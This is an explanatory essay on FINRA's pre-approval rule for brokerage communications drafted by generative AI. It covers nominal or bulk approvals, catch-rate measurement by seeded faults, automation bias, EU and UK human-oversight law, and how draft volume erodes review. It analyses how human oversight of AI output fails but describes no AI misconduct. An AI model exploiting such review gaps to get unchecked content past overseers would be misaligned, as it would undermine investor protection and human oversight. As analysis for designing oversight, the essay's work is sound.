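# Principal pre-approval of communications when AI writes the drafts

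## What principal pre-approval requires and how AI drafts fall under it

Principal pre-approval is a requirement in United States securities regulation that a qualified supervisor at a brokerage firm, called a principal, approve most kinds of written messages to retail investors before the firm uses them. It covers advertisements, web pages, brochures, mass emails and sales scripts, and each one needs its own approval. The requirement took shape when people wrote all the drafts. Generative AI can now write drafts faster than any principal can read them, and in July 2026 the industry's regulator proposed letting firms decide which messages need approval in advance.

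The firms in question are broker-dealers, which trade securities such as shares, bonds and fund units for customers (as brokers) and for their own account (as dealers). Two bodies oversee them: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency responsible for the securities markets, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation. Almost every broker-dealer that does business with the public must join FINRA, which writes rules for its members, examines them and disciplines them. The SEC oversees FINRA and decides whether to approve its proposed rule changes.

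A principal is a person who has passed a FINRA examination for supervisors and registered with FINRA in that role. Different examinations cover different products. For example, according to FINRA's advertising FAQ, a principal with the broad Series 24 registration may approve an advertisement for a business development company, a fund that invests mostly in smaller businesses, but a principal with only the Series 26, which covers mutual funds and variable insurance contracts, may not. Since only a person can hold the registration, software cannot give the approval under the current rule.

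### Three categories of message

How closely a firm must control a message depends first on who receives it. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, the rule now in force, divides written communications, including electronic ones, into three categories.

| Category | Recipients | Control before use |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days | A principal approves each one, unless an exception applies |
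| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 calendar days | No general duty to approve; the firm sets risk-based review procedures |
| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | Whatever the firm's written procedures prescribe |

A retail investor is anyone who is not an institutional investor, whether or not they have an account with the firm. Institutional investors include banks, government bodies, retirement plans with at least 100 participants, and individuals with at least $50 million in assets. A surgeon with $10 million in savings is therefore a retail investor.

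The count includes everyone to whom the firm makes a message available, so a public web page is a retail communication as soon as it goes up, even if only three people ever read it. A letter that a broker sends to 25 clients in a month is correspondence, but it becomes a retail communication if a 26th client gets it that month. Counting recipients this way requires knowing whether two messages are the same communication. Rule 2210 does not define a single communication, though this gap hardly mattered with printed brochures.

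### The duty to approve and its exceptions

In one sentence, paragraph (b)(1)(A) requires an "appropriately qualified registered principal" to approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. The sentence does not specify how long the principal must spend on the draft, what the principal must compare it with, or how anyone could later tell that the principal read it.

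A supervisory analyst, who holds a separate registration, can approve research reports in place of a principal. A firm can also use a piece without its own principal's approval if another firm has filed it with FINRA, FINRA has responded that it appears consistent with FINRA standards, and the firm reusing it has not materially altered it.

The exceptions in paragraph (b)(1)(D) matter more for AI. They free three kinds of retail communication from prior approval, on condition that the firm supervises them as it supervises correspondence:

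- market letters and similar commentary that fall outside the definition of a research report and make no investment recommendation;
- anything posted on an "online interactive electronic forum";
- anything that neither makes a financial or investment recommendation nor promotes a product or service of the firm.

The exception for non-promotional messages covers many routine communications. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-29*, the 2012 circular that announced the present rule, gives as examples a message that an account statement is available online and one with the date of an expected dividend. In the FAQ, FINRA adds commentary on the day's market, economic news and factual explanations of retirement accounts. A notice telling members of a retirement plan that one fund will replace another is normally exempt, but if the firm adds a headline that promotes the new fund, the notice generally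 counts as promotional. Because a single sentence can change how the rule treats a draft, someone has to notice when a draft contains one.

### What a compliant message looks like

A principal must check the draft against the content standards in paragraph (d). The general standards apply to every category of communication. A message must be fair and balanced, give a sound basis for evaluating the facts, and not omit material information if the omission would mislead. FINRA prohibits any "false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading" claim. Firms must also provide detail and explanation suited to the audience.

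The rules also set specific requirements. A retail communication that compares two investments must disclose every material difference between them, including costs, liquidity and tax treatment. Fund performance figures must come with the maximum sales charge and the fund's annual expense ratio. If a firm pays more than $100 for a testimonial about investment performance, it must label the testimonial as paid. A checklist or simple program can confirm that an expense ratio is present, but deciding whether the paragraph above it gives a balanced picture of the fund requires judgement.

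Firms generally may not predict investment performance. There are three long-standing exceptions: a firm may use invented figures to show how mathematics such as compounding works, it may offer analysis tools that meet a separate FINRA rule, and its research reports may give a price target that has a reasonable basis. In October 2026 the SEC approved another exception, for projected performance and targeted returns. Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, lists its conditions. The firm must have procedures to ensure that the projection is relevant to the audience's likely finances and objectives, it must explain the assumptions and risks, and it must keep records of where the figures came from. The exception generally doesn't cover mass-market advertising. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Broker/Dealer Firms Receive Green Light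 on Projecting Investment Performance, Targeted Returns*, the association of state securities regulators had refused to support the change without stronger safeguards for retail investors. A principal needs the recipient list to judge a sentence about a target return, because the same sentence can be lawful in a message to one group of investors and a violation in a message to another.

### Filing and records

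Firms must also file some retail communications with FINRA's Advertising Regulation Department, whose staff review them and reply by letter. For its first year, a new member must file widely disseminated material at least ten business days before first use. Established firms file most advertising for mutual funds, and for certain complex products such as structured notes, within ten business days after first use. FINRA can order a firm that has departed from the standards to file in advance, and it can demand material for a spot check. A principal must still approve a communication before the firm files it, even where an exception to pre-approval would otherwise apply.

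For every retail communication, the firm keeps a copy, the dates of first and last use, the source of any statistical table or chart, and a record of which principal approved it and when. If no principal approved it in advance, the firm must instead record the name of the person who "prepared or distributed" it. SEC rules require firms to keep these records for at least three years.

### The looser regime for correspondence

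Correspondence falls under FINRA's general supervision rule, *3110. Supervision*. Paragraph (b)(4) requires each firm to have written procedures for reviewing incoming and outgoing correspondence, suited to its business, size, structure and customers. The reviews must identify customer complaints, instructions, transfers of money or securities, and subjects that need review under other rules. A principal must conduct the reviews and document them in writing.

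For other subjects, the firm decides on risk-based principles how much to review and when, and it can review messages after they are sent. If it does not review everything before use, supplementary paragraph .06 requires it to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and follow up to check that they comply. Under paragraph .08, the principal can delegate parts of the review to unregistered people but remains responsible for the result. Paragraph .09 requires records that make it possible to determine who prepared an outgoing message and who reviewed it.

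Paragraph .07 requires evidence of review to identify the reviewer, the item, the date and what the firm did about any significant problem. It also states, "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." The pre-approval paragraph of Rule 2210 has no such sentence, which is odd because pre-approval is the stricter regime. FINRA's text is therefore more explicit about what counts as reviewing a letter to one client than about what counts as approving an advertisement to a million people. A principal could still hardly defend approving unread drafts, because the firm's general duty to supervise reasonably also covers pre-approval.

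### How the line came to run where it does

The present text derives from the older rulebooks of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, and the New York Stock Exchange. NASD had six categories of communication. Principals had to approve advertisements, sales literature and reprints of independent articles in advance. Institutional material and unscripted public appearances needed no approval, and correspondence needed it only when it went to 25 or more existing customers and recommended an investment or promoted the firm. The exchange's Rule 472 imposed a similar approval duty on its members.

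The consolidation that FINRA announced in 2012 took effect on 4 February 2013. It cut the six categories to three and dropped the distinction between existing and prospective customers, so only the number of recipients mattered. It also extended the exception for non-promotional messages, which had covered only letters to existing customers, to all retail communications. The supervision rules followed on 1 December 2014, when Rule 3110 replaced the earlier NASD rule (FINRA, *Regulatory Notice 14-10*).

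In 1999 NASD treated a broker's remarks in an internet chat room like a talk to a roomful of investors, which no one can approve beforehand. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 10-06*, issued in January 2010, extended the same treatment to real-time exchanges on blogs and social networks. Firms could supervise these exchanges afterwards by reading samples or searching for suspicious words, an approach that FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 11-39* confirmed the next year. Static content, such as a profile page, stays up until its owner changes it and still needs a principal's approval before posting. According to a footnote in the 2010 notice, updating a page often does not make it interactive, because the test is real-time communication with other people.

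The 2013 rule included this distinction in the exception for interactive forums. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-18* (2017) addressed newer formats, confirming, for example, that firms must keep business text messages and that a firm that shares someone else's article becomes responsible for its content. The distinction had always rested on the assumption that a person in live conversation speaks without preparation. Software that composes replies in real time fits the word "interactive" reasonably well, but the firm chose and configured that software, and could have tested it, before any customer wrote to it.

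### Four jobs an approval can do

Rule 2210 does not state the purpose of prior approval. Its provisions suggest four purposes, which are worth separating because AI drafting affects each one differently.

The obvious purpose of pre-approval is filtering. A principal checks the draft against the content standards and stops or corrects a faulty one before an investor can act on it, whereas review after use can at best limit the harm.

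Approval may also deter careless drafting. A marketing writer who expects a colleague to send back an exaggerated claim has a reason not to write it. The prospect of rejection doesn't affect a language model, but it might make the employee who prompts the model or the team that configures it more careful, if rejected drafts are sent back to them.

The principal's signature also fixes responsibility for a communication, but only by identifying a particular person who cannot later disclaim it. The firm is liable for its communications with or without that signature, and FINRA has confirmed that this holds "regardless of whether they are generated by a human or AI technology".

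Finally, approval leaves a record, which lets an examiner reconstruct years later what went out, when, and on whose authority.

A principal who clicks "approve" without reading still leaves a complete record and takes responsibility for the message, but filters nothing. Writers who find out will presumably take less care with their drafts. So a firm's paperwork can be in order even when approval no longer filters messages or encourages careful writing, the two functions that protect investors before a message goes out.

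### Where AI drafts fit

FINRA has not written separate rules for AI. *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) creates no new requirements, but tells members that FINRA's rules are technology neutral and apply to generative AI as to any other tool, including tools bought from outside vendors. Firms should evaluate such a tool before deploying it. If they use AI in supervision, for example to review correspondence, their procedures should address the model's reliability and accuracy. In May 2024, FINRA said that chatbot messages may be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them.

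So the firm has to apply tests built for human drafts. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), the proposal to end mandatory pre-approval, concedes that this is hard in practice, because the applicable standard depends on how widely a message is distributed and whether it recommends or promotes something. A person who writes an email can usually answer both questions before sending it, but the text of an AI-generated reply doesn't exist until the customer has asked something.

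Suppose a marketing team has a language model write an email promoting a bond fund to send to 40,000 customers. The email is a retail communication that promotes a product, so a principal must approve it before the firm sends it, and the firm must ordinarily file it with FINRA within ten business days of first use. These requirements apply whether a person or a model wrote the draft. If the email only told customers that new account statements were ready, the firm could send it without prior approval.

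A chatbot on the firm's website might answer "Why should I open a retirement account with you?" with the same stored text every time. Each customer sees the answer alone, but far more than 25 customers see it within a month. The closest precedent is the telephone sales script, which a broker reads to one person at a time. FINRA counts a script as a retail communication once the firm uses it with more than 25 retail investors in 30 days. By that logic, a principal must approve the stored answer before it goes live, and one approval can cover its later uses because the text is fixed.

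This reading has two weak points. First, a firm might call the chat window an interactive electronic forum and claim the exception. A private exchange with a program is a poor match for the forums in the older guidance, which were chat rooms, online seminars and social networks where people talked to one another, but the chatbot FAQ does not address the point. Second, a language model that composes its answers will rarely phrase one the same way twice. Rule 2210 has a test of material alteration for reusing another firm's filed piece, and similar tests for when a firm must file again, but none for how much a firm's own approved text can change before it needs a new approval.

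If a customer asks why their portfolio fell in March and the model writes an explanation based on their actual holdings, the reply is correspondence because only one person receives it. No principal needs to review it before it is sent. If the model also recommended a trade, Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's conduct standard for recommendations to retail customers, would apply too, but the reply would still not be a retail communication.

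The conditions attached are hard to apply to AI drafts. A firm that does not read all correspondence before use must train its staff in the procedures, and FINRA's chatbot FAQ repeats this condition without adapting it to messages that no employee writes. Testing the model is the natural substitute, but the training clause does not mention it. The records must also show who prepared the message, and it is unclear whether that means the employee who configured the chatbot, the vendor or nobody. The threshold of 25 is a rough measure of how many investors one mistake can reach, but it misses the scale at which a chatbot can repeat an error. When a hundred brokers write their own letters, one broker's misunderstanding mostly affects that broker's clients, whereas a chatbot that misstates a fund's withdrawal terms can repeat the error to thousands of people in messages that each count as correspondence.

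The hardest case arises when a firm has a model rewrite one fund advertisement for 5,000 customers, using each customer's age, holdings and past questions, so that no two receive the same text. A literal reading of the rule allows the firm to treat these as 5,000 messages with one recipient each, which makes them correspondence and exempts them all from prior approval. That reading would let any firm avoid the duty by varying its wording. The rule's history also counts against it, because NASD treated form letters as sales literature, and FINRA says that what used to be sales literature is now generally a retail communication.

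If the variants are one retail communication, it is still unclear what the principal must approve. Reading the common text is plausibly enough when only the name and account balance change. But when the model has chosen which benefits and risks to mention, a principal who has read only the common text has not read what customers will get, and the variant for a 70-year-old may omit the warning about losses. The filing rules let a firm update the figures in a previously filed template without filing it again, but that exclusion does not apply to approval.

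The literal reading is also strange because it may require less approval when the model has far more freedom with the text. If a firm writes 5,000 versions for groups of 30 customers, every version is plainly a retail communication and a principal must approve all 5,000, but if it writes a separate version for each customer, it arguably needs no approval. Neither the chatbot FAQ nor Notice 24-09 has a rule for counting variants. A firm that finds the rules ambiguous can ask for an interpretation, as FINRA suggests.

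## What makes an approval meaningful

An approval is meaningful if the approver would have withheld it had the draft been faulty. A signature on a sound draft doesn't show this, because it looks the same whether or not anyone read the draft. Five conditions can supply what Rule 2210 leaves undefined, and the email promoting a bond fund to 40,000 customers can serve as a test of all five. Suppose the fund buys back its shares only four times a year, but the language model has written that customers can take their money out whenever they need it.

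The principal must see the whole item. If the approval screen shows an email but not the web page its button opens, the principal cannot catch a false promise on that page, however carefully they read the email. Sometimes, as with a target return, the recipient list is also part of the item.

The principal must also know both the rules and the product. Someone who knows Rule 2210 well but hasn't read the fund's prospectus would probably approve the sentence about withdrawals, because it is fluent and makes no prediction. A specialist in the product would catch that sentence but might overlook a performance figure presented without the fund's maximum sales charge.

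To give meaningful approval, the principal needs enough time to read the draft and compare it with the prospectus. If twelve drafts arrive at 4.40 pm for release at 5 pm, they have 100 seconds for each.

The principal must be able to refuse without penalty. Every approval system has some way to refuse, but the principal may be penalized for using it. A principal who reports to the head of sales, and whose predecessor got a poor appraisal for holding up a campaign, may notice a false promise in a draft and approve it anyway. Smaller penalties can have the same effect, for example when approving takes one click but refusing takes a written explanation and an argument with marketing.

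The last condition is that the principal would refuse a faulty draft. A principal could meet the others and still approve the email, perhaps because the model's last 300 drafts were clean and this one reads just as well. The tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it is called automation bias. No one catches every fault, so this condition is a matter of degree, measured by the catch rate. The refusals must also be selective, because a principal could stop every faulty draft by refusing everything unread.

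An approval that fails these conditions can still be valid on paper. In a nominal approval, a person records consent without examining the item. A bulk approval covers many items with one action, and is nominal if the person has not examined them. The log looks the same whether a principal read all 40 drafts before approving them with one click or read only the subject lines. Legal responsibility does not require inspection. A chief executive may be responsible for a firm's advertising without being expected to have read it. This responsibility gives a person with power over budgets and staffing a reason to care about the drafts, but it does not screen them. If a firm uses a principal's signature only to assign responsibility, the signature is misleading when an examiner takes it as proof of inspection.

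### Why a high approval rate proves little

An approval rate close to 100% doesn't prove that a principal is rubber-stamping, because a careful principal also approves nearly everything when few drafts are faulty. Suppose a principal reviews 1,000 drafts, 50 of them faulty, and catches 80% of the faulty ones without refusing any sound ones. The principal refuses 40 and approves 960, or 96%, and 10 faulty drafts go out. If a better model writes the next 1,000 drafts and only 5 are faulty, the same principal, working just as carefully, refuses 4 and approves 99.6%. In a month with 250 such drafts, this principal refuses one on average and has about a 37% chance of refusing none (0.996 to the power of 250). In a month without refusals, the principal's approval rate is 100%, the same as that of someone who approves every draft without reading it.

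A lower approval rate isn't much more informative. If *p* is the fault rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of sound drafts that the principal wrongly refuses, then:

refusal rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

A refusal rate alone cannot determine three unknowns. A rate of 4% fits a principal who catches 80% of faults when 5% of drafts are faulty. It also fits one who catches only 10% of faults when 40% of drafts are faulty, and so approves 360 faulty drafts in every thousand reviewed. The refusal rate becomes useful once the firm has a separate estimate of the fault rate. If an outside check finds that 10% of drafts are faulty and the principal refuses 0.4% of drafts, the principal is catching at most 4% of the faults.

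### Measuring the catch rate

A firm can measure the catch rate by seeding faults. Someone takes sound drafts, deletes an expense ratio from one, adds a false withdrawal promise to another, and slips them into the principal's queue, with a block that stops them from going out even if the principal approves them. Suppose the principal catches 24 of 30. The estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 90% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples. At those catch rates, if 50 of 1,000 drafts had real faults, between 5 and 19 faulty drafts would get through. If the principal caught 240 of 300 seeded faults, the interval would narrow to between 75% and 84%.

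It takes far fewer seeds to detect a principal who reads nothing. A reviewer who catches 80% of seeds would miss five independent ones in a row only about once in 3,000 tries.

The result holds only for faults like the seeded ones. A principal who spots every missing expense ratio may still approve a paragraph that plays down the risks, so the firm should report each type of fault separately. This makes each sample even smaller, and 8 faults caught out of 10 gives an interval from 49% to 94%. Heavy seeding can also inflate the reviewer's catch rate, because it makes faults more common and people tend to miss more of them when they are rare.

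An independent second review can estimate the principal's catch rate without planted faults. Suppose a second reviewer reads the same 1,000 drafts without seeing the principal's decisions. The principal finds 40 faulty drafts, the second reviewer finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. The principal caught 28 of the second reviewer's 35, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. The estimated total is 40 × 35 / 28 = 50 faulty drafts, of which the two reviewers together found 47. The method assumes that a fault one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other. Two people with the same training probably overlook some of the same subtle faults, which would make both estimated catch rates too high. If only 5 drafts in 1,000 are faulty, reviewing 1,000 drafts twice also finds too few faults for a useful estimate, so planting faults works better when the drafting model is good.

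Time per item and edit rates are easy to collect, but they are weaker evidence. A principal who reads 240 words a minute needs five minutes for a 1,200-word brochure, so a log that shows 20 seconds rules out a full reading. A log that shows ten minutes doesn't prove the principal read it, because they may have spent some of that time on a phone call. Edits prove that somebody changed the text, but not that they checked its content, since a principal with an edit target can meet it by moving commas. A count of edits that corrected a breach of the content standards is more useful, though, like the refusal rate, it falls as the drafts improve.

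A firm could also ask principals to explain what they approved. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose this for AI laboratories, where AI now writes most of the code, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They consider approval without comprehension meaningless. Under their proposal, an independent auditor picks a piece of work, and the people responsible must explain it without AI help. If they fail, development of that piece stops until they correct the failure. A principal who cannot say when the bond fund buys back its shares did not check the sentence about withdrawals. A good explanation is weaker evidence about the catch rate, because a principal may understand one email well and still have skimmed fifty others.

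### The legal tests in Europe and Britain

European and British law describes what a human reviewer must be able to do more fully than FINRA does. These provisions mostly concern decisions about people, such as refusing a loan, and would rarely cover an advertisement for a fund.

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes some uses in hiring and credit scoring but not the drafting of fund advertisements. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the Act's provision on human oversight, requires such systems to be built so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd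 against a database, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. These requirements do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from December 2027, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 covers what overseers can do much more than what they would do. Bodkin and colleagues note that it leaves the required depth of understanding unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act neglects design and context as causes of automation bias because it focuses on the companies that provide AI systems. They also argue that the duty to enable awareness of the bias will be hard to enforce. A vendor can warn users about over-reliance, but the brokerage firm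 decides how many drafts a principal gets each day.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, that wording would exclude any decision a person had clicked to approve. European regulators have closed that gap with guidance that requires oversight to be more than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, an early compromise draft among the member states dropped a change that would have weakened Article 22. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the European Parliament had yet to settle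 its position.

Under *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what counts. The provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives criteria in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the authority to change it, have suitable training, and consider the relevant data. These criteria apply to every decision, so ad hoc spot checks are not enough. Designing the system also does not count as involvement in its decisions.

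| Condition | FINRA Rule 2210 | EU AI Act, Article 14 | ICO draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the whole item | Approval of each communication | Ability to interpret the output | Account of the relevant data and factors |
| Knows the rules and the product | Suitable registration | Understanding of the system's capacities and limits | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks |
| Has enough time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
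| Can refuse without penalty | Not mentioned | Power to override; penalties not mentioned | Authority to alter the decision; penalties not mentioned |
| Would refuse a faulty item | Not mentioned | Awareness of automation bias | "Actual impact on the outcome" |

The consequences of failing the tests also differ. A firm that uses a promotional email without a principal's approval breaks Rule 2210. If a British company's reviewers merely click through, the law treats its decisions as solely automated. Such decisions are often permitted, provided that the company informs the people affected and lets them contest the decision and obtain human intervention. It is still uncertain how firm the ICO's criteria will be. The guidance is out for consultation and will inform a statutory code, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and the ICO (2026) acknowledges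 evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

### Green's argument that oversight mandates can do harm

The legal tests assume that a well-placed reviewer will improve decisions. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this assumption is mostly false and that acting on it makes matters worse.

Green's argument starts with a review of 41 laws, guidance documents and other policy texts. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that these policies let governments use algorithms on condition that a person oversees the individual decisions. This premise fits FINRA's rule poorly, because the duty to approve long predates AI drafting and so wasn't adopted to make it acceptable. A firm could still use the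 rule that way, by assuring anyone who doubts its drafting model that a principal signs everything.

Green's second premise is that people cannot oversee algorithms effectively. They defer to algorithms when they shouldn't, and when they override one, they often make the decision worse. Training reduces automation bias without removing it, and explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. Most of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, where the reviewer cannot look up the answer and the algorithm may well predict better than the reviewer. A principal who doubts a sentence about withdrawals can check the prospectus, but no document settles whether a paragraph is fair and balanced, so Green's evidence is more relevant to that judgment.

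Green also accepts that better oversight may be possible. In one American county, child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can help. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree with Green that an overseer's presence does not guarantee reliable oversight, but blame much of the problem on design and working conditions. They recommend deliberate pauses, job rotation and training in recognising fatigue. If they are right, a firm can make its overseers somewhat more reliable, and could use seeded faults to test whether a change has raised the catch rate.

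Green reasons that oversight legitimizes flawed systems when it reassures officials without reducing errors, because governments will then adopt systems they should have rejected. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's supreme court acknowledged flaws in a tool that predicts reoffending but allowed its use in sentencing because judges kept their discretion. Green replies that a tool too poor to use without overrides should be improved or dropped. The same holds for a drafting model whose work a principal must refuse a third of the time. The case does not prove that the court would have banned the tool had it known how little discretion helps, and the claim about legitimation depends on such counterfactuals.

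The final premise concerns blame. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the system's three vendors and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A brokerage firm cannot escape its liability to FINRA by blaming a principal, but inside the firm, a principal with more drafts than anyone could review might be blamed instead of the managers who set the workload. However, Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias. Personal responsibility can therefore improve review, though presumably only if the reviewer has the time and authority to act on it.

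Green argues that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval. This counts against untested sign-off, but it doesn't support dropping sign-off and letting the algorithm decide alone.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows what part of that evidence might look like. Its method picks the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target, then tests it on cases not used to choose it. In an audit of patient records, two AI systems were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. For policies that either accept a finished answer or pass it to a person, the method can replay saved AI runs. A replay can show which cases would reach a clinician,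 but not how carefully the clinician would read a case after reviewing many others.

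## How volume reduces the time for each review

A brokerage firm can use a language model to produce thousands of extra drafts in an afternoon, but it can't add principals as quickly because they must first pass an examination. In the meantime, each new draft leaves less review time for the others. If two principals each have six hours a day for review, they have 720 minutes between them. That allows ten minutes per draft for 72 drafts, one minute for 720, and six seconds for 7,200. A principal who reads 240 words a minute can read 24 words in six seconds.

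Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, writes the constraint as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*. *V* is the number of items, *L* is the reviewer time that each one needs at the required depth, and *C* is the reviewer time available. Once *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, reviewers must skip some items or read them less thoroughly. The expected damage is then:

released faults = drafts × fault rate × (1 − catch rate)

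The catch rate depends on how long the principal spends on each draft. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that each further minute of review removes fewer errors than the last, and that some errors may survive any amount of reading. Suppose, for example, that 5% of drafts are faulty and that a principal catches 80% of the faults in ten minutes but could never catch more than 90%. A curve of this kind then gives a catch rate of 0.9 × (1 − e^(−0.22*t*)) after *t* minutes of reading.

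| Drafts a day | Time for each | Catch rate | Faults caught | Faults released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 10 minutes | 80% | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 720 | 1 minute | 18% | 6.4 | 29.6 |
| 7,200 | 6 seconds | 2% | 7.0 | 353 |

The percentages are invented, but with any curve of this general shape, the number of faults caught levels off while the number released keeps growing. Here, the number caught levels off at about seven a day, and a hundredfold rise in drafts leads to about 490 times as many released faults. The firm could miss this if it mistook the more than doubling of refusals for stricter review, or the fall in the refusal rate from 4% to 0.1% for better drafts.

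Daily averages also understate the pressure on reviewers, because drafts don't arrive evenly. Bartolucci and Vivo treat review as a queue, in which the average wait depends partly on *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of time reviewers are busy. This factor is 1 when they are busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, so long waits begin well before principals run out of time. In the model, a reviewer who weighs errors against delay responds to congestion by letting more low-risk drafts through unchecked and spending less time on the rest. Under Rule 2210, a principal who lets a promotional draft through unchecked is approving it unread.

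### What a firm can change

If a firm has more drafts than its principals can read properly, it can write fewer drafts, add reviewers, spend less time on each draft, or review only some of them. These are the only options, because total review time equals the number of drafts reviewed times the time spent on each.

Adding reviewers soon becomes expensive. At ten minutes per draft, reviewing 7,200 drafts a day would take 200 principals. Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. A tool that halves the review time per draft would postpone it by the same amount. To keep up indefinitely, capacity would have to grow at the same rate as the load.

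Whether skimming every draft catches more faults than reading a few properly depends on how much a principal notices in the first seconds. On the curve above, a principal who spends six seconds on each of 7,200 drafts catches 7.0 faults, while one who spends ten minutes on each of 72 drafts and releases the rest unread catches 2.9. But the curve assumes that reading is most productive at the start. If a principal needs half a minute to open a draft and work out what it promotes, a six-second review catches nothing. The current rule requires approval of every promotional draft, so it pushes an overloaded firm towards skimming even if reading fewer drafts properly would catch more.

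### Whether firms produce this many messages

There is little public evidence that brokerage firms write thousands of promotional drafts a day. The best count comes from FINRA, which received 177,399 filings of retail communications from 593 members between 2023 and 2025. The mean was 299 per member over the three years, but the median was eight. If a single firm had made all the filings, it would have made about 240 each working day, and the two principals in the example could have spent three minutes on each. Firms must also approve many communications that they don't have to file, and nobody has published how many.

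The much larger figures in circulation count retained messages, most of which would never go to a principal for approval. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), a letter from the industry's main trade association, draws on small informal surveys in which large firms reported keeping 28 million communications on a typical weekday. The letter's annual figure of over 1 trillion is an arithmetical mistake, since 28 million on each of 250 weekdays is 7 billion. The retained messages include internal emails and chats, as well as material that firms keep only because they are unsure whether they may delete it. Software already sends many price alerts and order confirmations, but these generally fall under the exception for non-promotional messages. A mass email to 40,000 customers needs only one approval, even if the firm keeps every copy.

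AI use at broker-dealers is spreading. According to *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Debevoise, FINRA's 2025 report listed only three uses of generative AI that firms had adopted: summarizing documents, analyzing data and looking up internal policies. The 2026 report, published in December 2025, added a dozen, including drafting marketing content and tailoring content to individual customers. Summarizing was still the most common. These findings don't show how many messages AI writes. In its July 2026 proposal, FINRA refers to the "potential speed and volume" of AI-generated communications and asks members how they are using AI to produce them.

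Some respondents describe a strain on reviewers. Collins writes that brokers and third parties can create a large volume of content relative to the staff who check advertising. Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal at Osaic, also reports growing volume. Neither gives a figure. The International Council for Derivative Trading (ICFDT) says FINRA reported in its notice that firms now generate communications at "machine speed", but the notice contains no such finding. The 172,898 filings that the council cites alongside this claim come to about 230 a working day across the whole industry.

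So 7,200 drafts a day is more a warning about what could happen than a description of an ordinary firm. Still, one personalized campaign could produce most of that volume. If a model rewrites an advertisement for 5,000 customers and every variant needs its own approval, two principals who spend the day on nothing else have 8.6 seconds for each.

### Faults that repeat across variants

Those 5,000 variants come from the same model, with the same instructions and product information, so their faults are unlikely to be independent. Suppose each variant has a 1% chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the number of faulty variants will fall between 36 and 64 about 95% of the time. If instead a fault appears either in every variant or in none, there is a 1% chance that all 5,000 customers get a faulty message and a 99% chance that none do. The expected number is 50 in both cases,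 but shared faults expose the firm to a rare large failure instead of regular small errors. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) raises the same concern about police use of AI, where automation can carry a single flaw to many people at once.

Repetition also makes careful reading more valuable. If every variant promises that customers can withdraw their money whenever they need it, a principal who spots the promise in one can stop it in all 5,000. A principal who doesn't know that the fund limits withdrawals will miss the false promise no matter how many variants they read.

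Many faults probably lie between these extremes. NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, pointed out in a 2025 letter to FINRA that AI responses can vary even when someone repeats the same question. A fault might also affect only one kind of customer. Suppose the model drops the warning about losses when it writes to customers over 70, who make up 2% of the list. A principal who reads 72 variants chosen at random has about a 23% chance of seeing none of the 100 faulty ones. Reading a few variants for each age group would remove that risk, but only if someone suspects that age matters.

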